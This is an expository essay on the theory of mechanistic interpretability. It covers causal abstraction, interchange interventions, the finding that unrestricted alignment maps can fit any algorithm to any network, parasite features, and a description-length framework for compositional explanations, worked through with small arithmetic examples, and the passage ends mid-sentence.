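We can calculate what function a part computes from its weights, but claims about its causal role need another kind of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder: associations, interventions and counterfactuals about a single case. Suppose a layer's activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request. This association doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we know the effect of that edit under the tested conditions, but not whether we have found the model's only mechanism for refusing.

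A description that predicts when a sparse autoencoder feature will fire is associational evidence. No amount of such evidence could distinguish P from Q, because their values are always equal.

### Causal abstraction on a network that adds

Causal abstraction tests a proposed causal role by intervening. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave the definition that most of this work uses, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in terms of a proposed algorithm, an alignment map, and interventions on both the algorithm and the network.

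Let the proposed algorithm first compute S = a + b and then the answer, S + c. This time the network has two hidden units, and neither of them holds a + b:

h1 = a + b + 3c,  h2 = a + b − c,  output = (h1 + h2) / 2.

An alignment map says which internal states stand for which variables. It rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates, one of which stands for S:

S = (h1 + 3h2) / 4,  C = (h1 − h2) / 4.

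The map has to be reversible so that we can edit the new coordinates and then convert them back to the network's own. Here the inverse is h1 = S + 3C and h2 = S − C.

An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source, and gives one variable in the base run the value it has in the source run. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7):

1. In the algorithm, the source gives S = 9. Putting this 9 into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is the answer the network should now give.
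2. The network's hidden state is (12, 0) for the base and (30, 2) for the source.
3. In the new coordinates (S, C), these states are (3, 3) and (9, 7).
4. Replacing the base's S with the source's gives (9, 3), which is (18, 6) in the network's own coordinates.
5. The rest of the network turns (18, 6) into (18 + 6) / 2 = 12, as required.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Without the alignment map, we would have to swap the neurons themselves. Swapping h1 gives 15 and swapping h2 gives 7, so neither neuron alone stands for S.

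In a real network, nobody knows the right formula in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, fixes how many coordinates each variable gets and then trains the alignment map on many pairs of inputs until the outputs match. The researchers then measure accuracy on held-out pairs.

An algorithm can fail this test. Suppose someone proposes that the network first computes T = b + c and then adds a. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (5, 4, 7) give the same hidden state, (30, 2), but T is 12 for the first and 11 for the second. No alignment map can get both values from the same hidden state, so the proposal fails.

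*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can agree under corresponding interventions without our knowing where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To locate them, we need an alignment that gives each one its own block of the network's variables.

### Checking an interpretation component by component

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) think this leaves too much untested. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, they propose axioms that also compare the intermediate steps. They borrow the idea from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by replacing their exact semantics with a simpler, approximate one.

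Their interpretation is a program with one step for each part of the network. An abstraction function α translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and a concretisation function γ translates the symbols back into activations. The program then has to pass four checks:

- **Component equivalence.** Translate the network's state before a part, apply the program's step, and compare the result with the translation of the network's state after that part.
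- **Prefix equivalence.** Make the same comparison, but run the program from the beginning instead of restarting it from the network's state.
- **Component replaceability.** Replace one part of the network with the program's step, using α and γ to translate, and see whether the final output stays the same.
- **Prefix replaceability.** Do the same with all the parts up to a given point.

Each check may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs from a stated distribution. Component equivalence is the equation for a structure-preserving map, with α as the meaning map and some failures allowed. The prefix checks are necessary because errors can accumulate. If 20 steps are each wrong on 5% of inputs, with no overlap, the whole program is wrong on every input.

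Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula, such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)", can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that it works by brute force. The first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons each check whether certain assignments of true and false to the variables make the formula true. The transformer answers yes if any of these neurons is active enough.

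They described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simpler descriptions just list assignments, any of which should activate the neuron. The more complex ones are decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active. The table gives upper confidence limits for the error rates in the two component checks:

| Step of the program | Intermediate states differ | Final output changes |
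|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate assignments (decision trees) | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Evaluate assignments (simple lists) | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Answer yes if any neuron is active | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The simple lists predict the neurons much less accurately but preserve the output better. Someone who checked only the output would have chosen the description less faithful to the mechanism.

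The results also depend on what counts as the same meaning. When Palumbo and colleagues treated "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" as the same clause, the parsing step matched perfectly on the test set. When the order mattered, the error limit rose to 84.9%. In the evaluation step, α counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but γ sets every active neuron to 2. Without this higher value, replacing the network's parts changed the output for up to 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the lists.

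Their other case study re-examined the small transformer that does modular addition with waves. Its intermediate values are continuous, so they had to decide when to count two values as equal. The match was perfect when they counted states in the second step as equal if they had the same later effects, but the error limit was 100% when they rounded the values to one decimal place instead. They acknowledge that ignoring differences with no later effect makes the comparison fairer but weakens the check on internal steps.

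### Fitting any algorithm to any network

In these four axioms, α and γ can be as complicated as the analyst likes. The general definition of causal abstraction puts no limit on the complexity of an alignment map either. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without such a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
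2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has hidden states that lead to it. Some language models may violate this assumption, because their last layer can make certain tokens impossible to output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one neuron in each layer unused.
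5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. The theorem is about the steps in between.

To follow the proof on the adding network, we let the inputs be whole numbers and add a third hidden unit, h3 = b, with an outgoing weight of zero. The unit has no effect on the output, but every input now has its own hidden state. We want to show that the network computes T = b + c first, although we know this is false.

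We assign each naturally occurring hidden state its own code number and write that number in all three new coordinates. For example, the base (1, 2, 3) might become (17, 17, 17) and the source (4, 5, 7) might become (42, 42, 42). Any one coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can let the first coordinate stand for T and look up T's value in a list.

Swapping the first coordinate then gives (42, 17, 17), a combination that no input produces. It still identifies both inputs, so we can compute the algorithm's output. T is 12 in the source and a is 1 in the base, so the output is 13. We then pick a hidden state that no input produces and that leads the network to output 13, such as (13.5, 12.5, 0), and define the map so that (42, 17, 17) translates back into it. Each output has uncountably many such states, and there are only countably many combinations, so there is always an unused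 state for the next combination. The finished map is reversible, and every interchange intervention succeeds.

The network contributes very little to this success, because the person who builds the map adds b and c, adds a to the sum, and then looks for a state that makes the network output the result.

The construction resembles Zadrozny's lookup tables, because both handle every case separately. But Zadrozny kept the parts and replaced their meanings, whereas Sutter and colleagues keep the meanings, which are the values of the algorithm's variables, and redefine which aspects of the hidden state count as the parts. Their proof is therefore closer to Janssen's, which constructs a grammar to fit meanings chosen beforehand.

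Zadrozny's result also concerns what we can write down, whereas an alignment map has to work on an existing network. We put the edited state back into the network, and the network's own weights produce the output. This is why the theorem about alignment maps needs assumptions about the network, and why it doesn't apply to the adding network before we add h3. An alignment map trained on examples also makes predictions about new inputs, and those predictions can be wrong.

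### The experiments on random networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: those that only select neurons, linear maps (rotations and reflections), and nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks.

One of their tasks came from Geiger and colleagues. A small network receives two pairs of vectors and is trained to output whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the vectors within each pair, then compares the two results. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, so the intermediate comparisons seemed easy to find only in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and this apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy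 even when the network had random weights.

For a more realistic task they used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete texts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it answers with the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size with random weights, which had learned nothing at all. (After training, the two smallest models were harder to fit, possibly because their hidden states had become too similar to one another.)

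The experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task and so doesn't cover the random models. Because a random transformer preserves the information in its input, a powerful enough map can compute the right name from the hidden state and then output a new state that produces it. In that case, the score measures what the map can do.

In the task with four vectors, Sutter and colleagues could not fit an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map they tried, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. They think their nonlinear maps were too small to represent it.

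### Counting the explanations that fit

Spurious explanations can also arise without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they listed every part of the network that computes XOR correctly by itself, and then every way to read each part's neurons as logic gates. A neuron can often be read in more than one way. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as true, and an AND gate if we count only 2 as true. A reading is valid if every later neuron in the circuit also behaves like a gate that acts on the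 earlier ones.

This search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The algorithm-first search started from two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate variables. It found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with some for each formula. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible.

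Larger networks had more explanations. These are median counts for networks with different numbers of neurons in each hidden layer:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuit-first search | Algorithm-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one valid circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search skipped the larger circuits. The table leaves out networks for which a search found nothing. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

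Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers had at most three neurons each, and listing all the circuits of a large network is impossible, so their results don't establish how many explanations fit a language model. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who believes that the problem disappears in larger networks.

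When several explanations fit the same network, one response is to prefer the simplest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity didn't narrow the choice to one. Another response is to accept more than one explanation. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If we only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so is good enough.

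Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations fit the evidence equally well, and claiming only what those explanations have in common. They call these explanations an equivalence class, and its size depends on which tests are available. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, so telling them apart requires something like a magnet. Similarly, many explanations fit the evidence about the XOR network, and further interventions might rule some of them out.

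### Restricting maps to linear ones

The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only linear alignment maps. A linear map cannot store a separate entry for each input, so the proof no longer works. The usual justification for this restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations.

Some of Sutter and colleagues' results favour this reply. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, and were close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every stage. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes the linear hypothesis look attractive, but say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even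 these maps may have learned part of the task.

The hypothesis is also an empirical claim that may be false for some variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols use clearly nonlinear representations, but that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. It also notes that neuroscientists, who often use linear maps to compare brains with models, disagree about whether such maps are too permissive or too restrictive. A researcher who allows only linear maps cannot use the results to test the hypothesis, because the method already assumes it.

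In any case, linear maps can also fit a false algorithm. In the adding network with the extra unit h3 = b, we can define these coordinates:

T = h3 + (h1 − h2) / 4,  A = (h1 + 3h2) / 4 − h3,  C = (h1 − h2) / 4.

T, A and C equal b + c, a and c, respectively. To repeat the earlier test, we take T = 12 from the source and keep A = 1 and C = 3 from the base. Translating back gives h1 = 19, h2 = 7 and h3 = 9, so the network outputs 13, as the false algorithm requires. This works for every pair of base and source inputs. Before we added h3, no map could make this algorithm fit, even though h3 has no influence on how the network adds.

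*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. In its hypothetical example, a model has an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing weights. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can combine the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The test then wrongly suggests that the model chooses the verb's number by the subject's gender.

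They call the result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another, normally unrelated, that steers the output. They found parasite features in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that success under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

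Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues report that, in an earlier dispute about a similar illusion, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that such an explanation can still be useful for prediction and control. The false account of the adding network is useful in this way, because anyone who edits T will get the output they expect. But under that account, the network adds b and c first, which misleads someone who wants to know the mechanism.

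If we restrict the map further, to rotations, neither the false algorithm nor the true one fits the adding network. With a rotation, we have to read S and change it along the same direction. In our example, changing S along the direction that reads it best moves the output only four-fifths of the required distance, from 6 to 10.8 instead of 12. So whether the network passes depends on which linear maps we allow.

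*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead requires that its linear maps never make a vector longer, so they cannot turn a faint trace of a variable into a strong signal. The paper notes that the alignment between two given causal models still need not be unique.

### New inputs and simpler maps

Testing on new inputs may also expose a spurious map. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on texts with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on texts with another set. The map had learned something about particular names, whereas the proposed algorithm should work for any name. Earlier tests did not show this because their new texts used familiar names, on which the trained maps did well. Anyone who claims that a map generalises therefore has to specify what was new about the test inputs.

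Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state in advance what conditions the data must meet for a method to find the variables, so that others can tell where a result should carry over. Some methods can provably recover a model's concepts, up to their order and scale, from pairs of inputs that differ in those concepts. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no such method can separate them. Likewise, if b and c were equal in every example given to the adding network, "a + b" and "a + c" would fit equally well.

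Requiring an interpretation to hold on new inputs excludes lookup tables but not parasite features. The linear map that reads b + c from the adding network works for all numbers, including untried ones. That pattern is real, but it is a mistake to attribute it to the network's own computation.

A third proposal is to penalise complicated maps. Researchers faced the same issue with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A sufficiently complex probe can memorise the answers, so good performance may be weak evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from the debate about probes. One compares a probe's performance with its ability to learn arbitrary labels. Another reports accuracy and complexity together, and another measures the number of bits needed to describe the probe and its errors.

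Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest how a similar remedy might work for alignment maps. As the largest Pythia model was trained, progressively simpler maps became sufficient. Nonlinear maps with one or two layers did not fit perfectly at the start of training but eventually did. The complexity of the simplest successful map may therefore be more informative about a network than the accuracy of the most powerful one. But researchers still have to decide how much complexity to accept for greater accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They recommend judging case by case whether there is reason to expect a linear encoding.

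## Can syntax and semantics be chosen together by a formal criterion?

Sutter and colleagues left open how much complexity an investigator should accept for greater accuracy. Gauderis and colleagues propose that the investigator first decide how large an error is tolerable, then look for the shortest explanation within that limit. They hold the function of the whole network fixed and vary its division into parts. Changing the division also changes which functions the parts compute, so this rule would choose the syntax and the meanings of the parts together.

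### Boxes, wires and functors

The framework builds on earlier work by Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. They describe AI models with string diagrams, in which wires stand for variables and boxes stand for processes that turn some variables into others. One of their examples predicts how slippery the floor will be outside a house:

```
           +-- f -- sprinkler --+
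season ----+                    +-- h -- wetness -- k -- slipperiness
           +-- g -- rain -------+
```

The diagram shows what depends on what but contains no numbers. We get predictions by assigning a set of possible values to each wire and a function to each box. For example, h might add 5 millimetres of water to the rainfall if the sprinkler is on, and k might divide the total by 20 and cap the result at 1. If 5 millimetres of rain fall while the sprinkler is on, the wetness is 10 and the slipperiness is 0.5.

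In mathematics, a category consists of objects, processes between them and a way to join processes end to end. The diagrams we can draw with these wires and boxes form one category, and sets and functions form another. A functor is a structure-preserving map from one category to another, like the map from arithmetic expressions to numbers. It gives the diagram that joins h to k the function we get by applying h's function and then k's. (The functors used here also respect placing boxes side by side.)

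Gauderis and colleagues define a compositional model as a list of four things, M = (D, S, C, ·):

- D is the diagram.
- S is the syntax, which contains every diagram we can build from the wires and boxes of D.
- C is the semantics, which contains the things that diagrams can stand for, such as functions between lists of numbers.
- · is the functor that assigns something in C to everything in S.

Nearly any AI model fits this definition. Tull and colleagues draw decision trees, transformers and causal models in this way. They point out that a diagram of a transformer does not show what its attention heads mean, so they define an interpretation separately.

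### Two interpretations that have to agree

An interpretation connects the model to a third collection, H, which contains terms that people understand. There are two routes to H. The syntax-based interpretation, I_S, assigns explanations to wires and boxes, such as "sprinkler" to one of the wires above. The semantics-based interpretation, I_C, assigns explanations to values and functions, such as "on" to the value 1 of the sprinkler. The two have to agree:

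I_S = I_C ∘ ·.

The sign ∘ means that we apply the map on the right first. So explaining a box directly must give the same result as looking up its function and then explaining that function.

Either interpretation can mislead us if we use it alone. Suppose we label k "water makes the floor slippery" because of its place in the diagram, but the function k has learned returns lower values for wetter floors. The label is false, but we can't tell this from the diagram. If we look only at what the whole model computes, we will give the same explanation to two models that compute the same thing by different steps, such as an insertion sort and a merge sort.

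The condition is hard to state precisely. In the floor model, rain, wetness and slipperiness all take real numbers as values. If I_C depends only on the set of values, then all three wires must have the same explanation. Tull and colleagues avoid this by attaching the names of the wires to each value and function before interpreting it, so that 0.5 can be a brightness on one wire and a size on another. Gauderis and colleagues leave the names out of their definition, which makes the condition too strict. But including the names allows two boxes that compute the same function to receive different explanations just because their wires have different names, which is one of the errors Gauderis and colleagues wanted the condition to prevent.

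Interpretations are usually partial because some components have no known explanation. Linear models and small decision trees count as interpretable in this framework because all their components have known explanations. But neither paper defines what makes a term understandable, and Tull and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is therefore not fully formal.

### Would a list of names count as faithful?

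Even when the two interpretations agree, they may be uninformative. Someone could describe every box as "a mathematical function", for instance. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require compositional faithfulness, which means that the explanation of each component must be detailed enough to reconstruct what the component computes. Formally, there has to be a reconstruction map I_C* from H back to C such that, for every box f,

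d(f, I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε.

Here d measures the difference between two functions, and ε is the largest difference the investigator will tolerate. The investigator can compute d on ordinary data, or on data from interventions if the explanation has to be causally faithful. Gauderis and colleagues, in a short summary of the framework for computational creativity researchers, add that explanations of creative systems must stay faithful outside the original distribution.

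They reason that anyone who can reconstruct every component can also reconstruct the behaviour of the whole. This is true if ε is zero, but otherwise small errors can grow through the network. If a component's output is wrong by 0.01 and each of the next nine components doubles any difference in its input, the final output is wrong by 5.12. Limiting each component's error therefore does not limit the error of the whole.

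A more basic difficulty is that the definition allows explanations that teach a reader nothing. Suppose we explain a network by giving each distinct function a different person's name, and use a list that pairs each name with the corresponding weights as the reconstruction map. Looking up "Alice" returns Alice's function exactly, so the explanation is compositionally faithful with ε = 0. It also satisfies the agreement condition, because the names depend only on the functions. The definition allows this because it only requires that a reconstruction map exist, and the map may contain any amount of information. For the same reason, even "a mathematical function" passes as an explanation if we draw the whole network as a single box.

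The names work much like Westerståhl's trick of pairing each expression with its meaning, because every description is unique.

### The length of an explanation

If the faithfulness condition doesn't exclude the names, a measure of complexity might. Gauderis and colleagues use the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best model of some data is the one that lets us state the data in the fewest bits:

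L(data) = L(model) + L(data | model).

For example, we can describe a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1, apart from two mistakes, by stating the rule and then the positions of the mistakes. This is much shorter than a list of all the digits. Gauderis and colleagues treat the network's function as the data and the explanation as the model:

L(D) = L(I_S(D)) + L(D | I_S(D)).

The first term on the right is the length of the explanation. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network. A list of names would make the second term large, because a reader who knows only that the parts are called Alice and Bob still needs all the weights. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on inaccuracy and minimise the first term alone, rather than the sum. They reason that we can do this because we have the network's exact function, unlike a scientist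 with noisy data. When they express that limit through a reconstruction map, they don't count the bits needed to describe the map.

The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows, so it is hard to measure. Gauderis and colleagues replace it with a sum of two costs:

L(M, I_S) = L^rep(M) + L^int(M, I_C).

Representation complexity, L^rep, is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the function of every box. Interpretation complexity, L^int, is the number needed to describe how those functions correspond to human terms. They prove that the sum is never smaller than the length of the explanation:

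L(I_S(D)) ≤ L(M, I_S).

The proof has two steps. First, because the two interpretations agree, applying I_C to the network's function gives the explanation, so describing I_C and that function is enough to specify the explanation. Second, we can describe the network's function by describing each part and the wiring.

The upper bound may be very loose. At 8 bits per weight, listing a network's billion weights takes 8 billion bits, while ten pages of plain text take about 240,000. Someone could lower the bound by cutting the representation to 6 billion bits without making the ten pages any shorter.

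Representation complexity is the same whatever we call the functions, so only interpretation complexity could exclude arbitrary names. But the instruction "name the functions in alphabetical order as they appear" is much shorter than any rule that relates functions to concepts such as fur or grammatical number. Arbitrary names therefore have lower interpretation complexity if we count plain bits. They have higher complexity only if the code for human terms also counts the effort of learning what each name stands for. Gauderis and colleagues clearly intend this, since they describe interpretation complexity as the difficulty of aligning functions with a reader's concepts, but they give no formula for measuring that effort. One solution would be to fix the reconstruction map in advance, as a language the reader already knows. Another would be to count the map's length as part of the explanation.

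### Refining a diagram

Since interpretation complexity is so hard to measure, Gauderis and colleagues concentrate on reducing representation complexity. A syntactic refinement, R, replaces each box in a diagram with a new arrangement of boxes that computes the same function:

· = ·′ ∘ R.

The refinement is compressive if the new model M′ has a representation complexity no higher than M's. Splitting a complicated box into simple ones usually adds wires, so it lowers the complexity only if the simpler boxes save more bits than the wires add.

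A compressive refinement could still produce parts that are harder to explain. The parsimony criterion states when the total cost does not rise:

L^rep(M) − L^rep(M′) ≥ L^int(M′, I_C) − L^int(M, I_C).

A refinement that saves 80 bits of representation is therefore worthwhile if it adds 50 bits of interpretation but not if it adds 100. The criterion is just a rearrangement of the definition of the total, so it adds no information about networks. Applying it requires measuring both the bits saved and the bits added.

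In practice, Gauderis and colleagues relax the equation for a refinement so that only the function of the whole diagram has to match, within a tolerance. This lets a new part cross the old boundaries, but it weakens the guarantee. Suppose we replace a program that uses merge sort with a shorter one that uses insertion sort. The replacement counts as a compressive refinement under the relaxed condition, even though it misdescribes the original's steps. The strict equation rules this out, because each step of the merge sort needs a counterpart with the same function. But it constrains only the steps in the original diagram. If we start with a single box labelled "sort", both algorithms are acceptable refinements.

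### One classifier, four diagrams

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate representation complexity with a small linear classifier. It takes 64 numbers and returns four scores, two for the kind of animal in a picture and two for its colour. Their code uses 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire. They compare three diagrams:

1. In the dense version, one box reads all 64 inputs. It has 4 × 64 = 256 weights and two wires, so the cost is 3 × 16 + 256 × 8 = 2096 bits.
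2. In the entangled version, a box f turns the first 32 inputs into four numbers. A box g computes the animal scores from these, and a box h computes the colour scores from the same four numbers and the other 32 inputs. This takes 208 weights and ten boxes and wires, so the cost is 10 × 16 + 208 × 8 = 1824 bits.
3. In the refined version, h no longer reads the output of f. That removes eight weights and one wire, and the cost is 9 × 16 + 200 × 8 = 1744 bits.

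They conclude that each step is an improvement, and that the last one also separates colour from animal. But the last step leaves the function unchanged only if the eight weights it removes had no effect, or a negligible one. If they had none, animal and colour were entangled only in the wiring, not in the computation. If they had a larger effect, the refined classifier computes a different function. The first step needs a similar assumption, because it removes the 64 weights that connected the last 32 inputs to the animal scores.

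The refined version is also far from the shortest. There is no nonlinearity between f and g, so we can multiply their matrices into a single box with 2 × 32 = 64 weights. With the colour box included, the diagram has 128 weights and seven boxes and wires, which take 7 × 16 + 128 × 8 = 1136 bits to describe. This merged version also has one fewer box to explain. Under the strict equation, it refines the dense version but not the entangled one, because nothing in it computes f. Someone who starts from the entangled diagram can therefore reach it only under the relaxed condition, which also lets an insertion sort stand in for a merge sort.

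The ranking also depends on the price of a box or wire:

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total at 16 bits each | Total at 60 bits each | Total at 80 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3 | 256 | 2096 | 2228 | 2288 |
| Entangled | 10 | 208 | 1824 | 2264 | 2464 |
| Refined | 9 | 200 | 1744 | 2140 | 2320 |
| Merged | 7 | 128 | 1136 | 1444 | 1584 |

If each box or wire takes c bits, the dense version takes 3c + 2048 bits, the entangled one 10c + 1664, and the refined one 9c + 1600. The dense version is therefore shorter than the entangled one once c exceeds about 55, and shorter than both once c exceeds about 75. Gauderis and colleagues say that their constants matter less than the direction of the inequality, but for their three diagrams the direction depends on the constants.

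The problem is less serious when the boxes are large. With ten times as many inputs, the dense version would beat the refined one only if each box or wire were assigned more than about 840 bits. But an investigator who wants parts small enough to understand will divide the network into many small boxes, and then the number of bits assigned to wiring matters again.

### Does the shortest account have to be understandable?

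A shorter description isn't always clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. They say good explanations are a particular kind of compression.

Gauderis and colleagues propose designing the code with human readers in mind. Every code corresponds to a set of expectations about which representations are probable, because an efficient code gives the most probable ones the shortest descriptions. We can therefore choose a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of representation we expect to be interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They call a code comonotonic if a representation with a shorter description is never harder to interpret. With such a code, every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion because it never increases interpretation complexity.

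The result is correct, but it moves the difficulty to the choice of code. To know that a code is comonotonic, we would have to know which representations are easier to interpret, and representation complexity was meant to let us avoid measuring that. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in the classifier example isn't comonotonic, so the guarantee does not apply there.

Gauderis and colleagues, who include Ayonrinde, hope that a suitable code exists because of a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in a suitable class, given enough time and good tools. Gauderis and colleagues use the weak version, in which people can understand most of the important behaviour. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts",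 which matter to the computation but cannot be translated into human terms by any explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They also leave it to others to define the class of intelligences and decide how to measure "most" of a network's behaviour. But they argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the principle, and that a convincing case against its weak version should lead researchers to consider changing direction.

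Even if weak optimism is true, it doesn't justify choosing the shortest decomposition. It implies that an understandable explanation exists, but that explanation might be longer than one nobody can follow. Gauderis and colleagues support choosing the shortest one by pointing out that methods favouring sparse or compact parts have often produced interpretable results. This is some evidence, although the researchers who developed those methods also chose forms of sparsity they expected to be readable.

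Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their theorems assumes optimism. If optimism fails for some network, they say, no compressive refinement will succeed under a comonotonic code, and we will learn this from the failure. But an unsuccessful search could also mean that the search was poor or that the code didn't match what people find easy. A researcher would need independent evidence about the code before attributing the failure to the network.

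Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves give a reason to doubt that one code could serve everyone. They think the best explanation depends on the reader's starting concepts and goals. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. In the framework, these two readers would choose different values of ε and might get different decompositions.

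### Small parts always exist

The second supporting assumption is that dividing a network into simple parts won't produce an exponentially large wiring diagram. If it did, nobody could put the parts back together. Gauderis and colleagues argue that the assumption holds because the functions that networks approximate are compositionally sparse.

*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) calls a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each depend on only a small, fixed number of variables, and whose number grows no faster than a polynomial in d. The paper proves that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property. The proof translates the computation into a circuit with a polynomial number of logic gates, each with only a few inputs.

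They use this to explain why deep networks work so well. A network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to approximate such a function to within an error of ε, whereas a deep network with the same structure as the function needs about d × ε^(−2). With ten variables and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, that is ten billion parameters for the shallow network and a thousand for the deep one.

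The theorem adds little for interpretability. A network's computation already consists of additions, multiplications and other operations on one or two numbers at a time, so we always had a decomposition into small parts, but nobody can read it. A polynomial in the number of inputs d can also be large, since d³ is a billion when d is a thousand.

The theorem also doesn't single out one decomposition. Insertion sort and merge sort are both built from small operations, and both sort any list in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find a particular structure, either. Danhofer and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit of polynomial size from examples of its inputs and outputs. They think real tasks are usually easier than this worst case, and that training on intermediate steps makes learning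 easier still. But a network may learn a task through a decomposition that nobody had in mind.

The framework is also untested. Gauderis and colleagues report no experiments, and they calculate representation complexity only for the classifier with 64 inputs. They don't measure interpretation complexity for any model. For larger networks, they suggest tensor networks, which express a large array of numbers as a combination of smaller ones and might make faithfulness and complexity efficient to compute. They also note that standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and suggest "epiplexity", a measure designed for observers with limited power, as a possible replacement. The closest work on a real language model is parameter decomposition, where the right penalty for complexity is also unsettled.

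### Charging for the dictionary

In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) give a related definition that does count the bits the list of names leaves out. They object that the usual principle of compositionality accepts even arbitrary meanings for idioms, and that it takes the parts and structure as given, which doesn't help when all we have is a table of a network's activations.

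They start from Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. For a table of activations Z, they assume that the shortest program has four components:

- a language, which states how probable each sequence of symbols is
- a sentence in that language for each row of the table
- a semantics f, which turns each sentence into a vector
- corrections for whatever f gets wrong.

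The compositionality of Z is then the ratio

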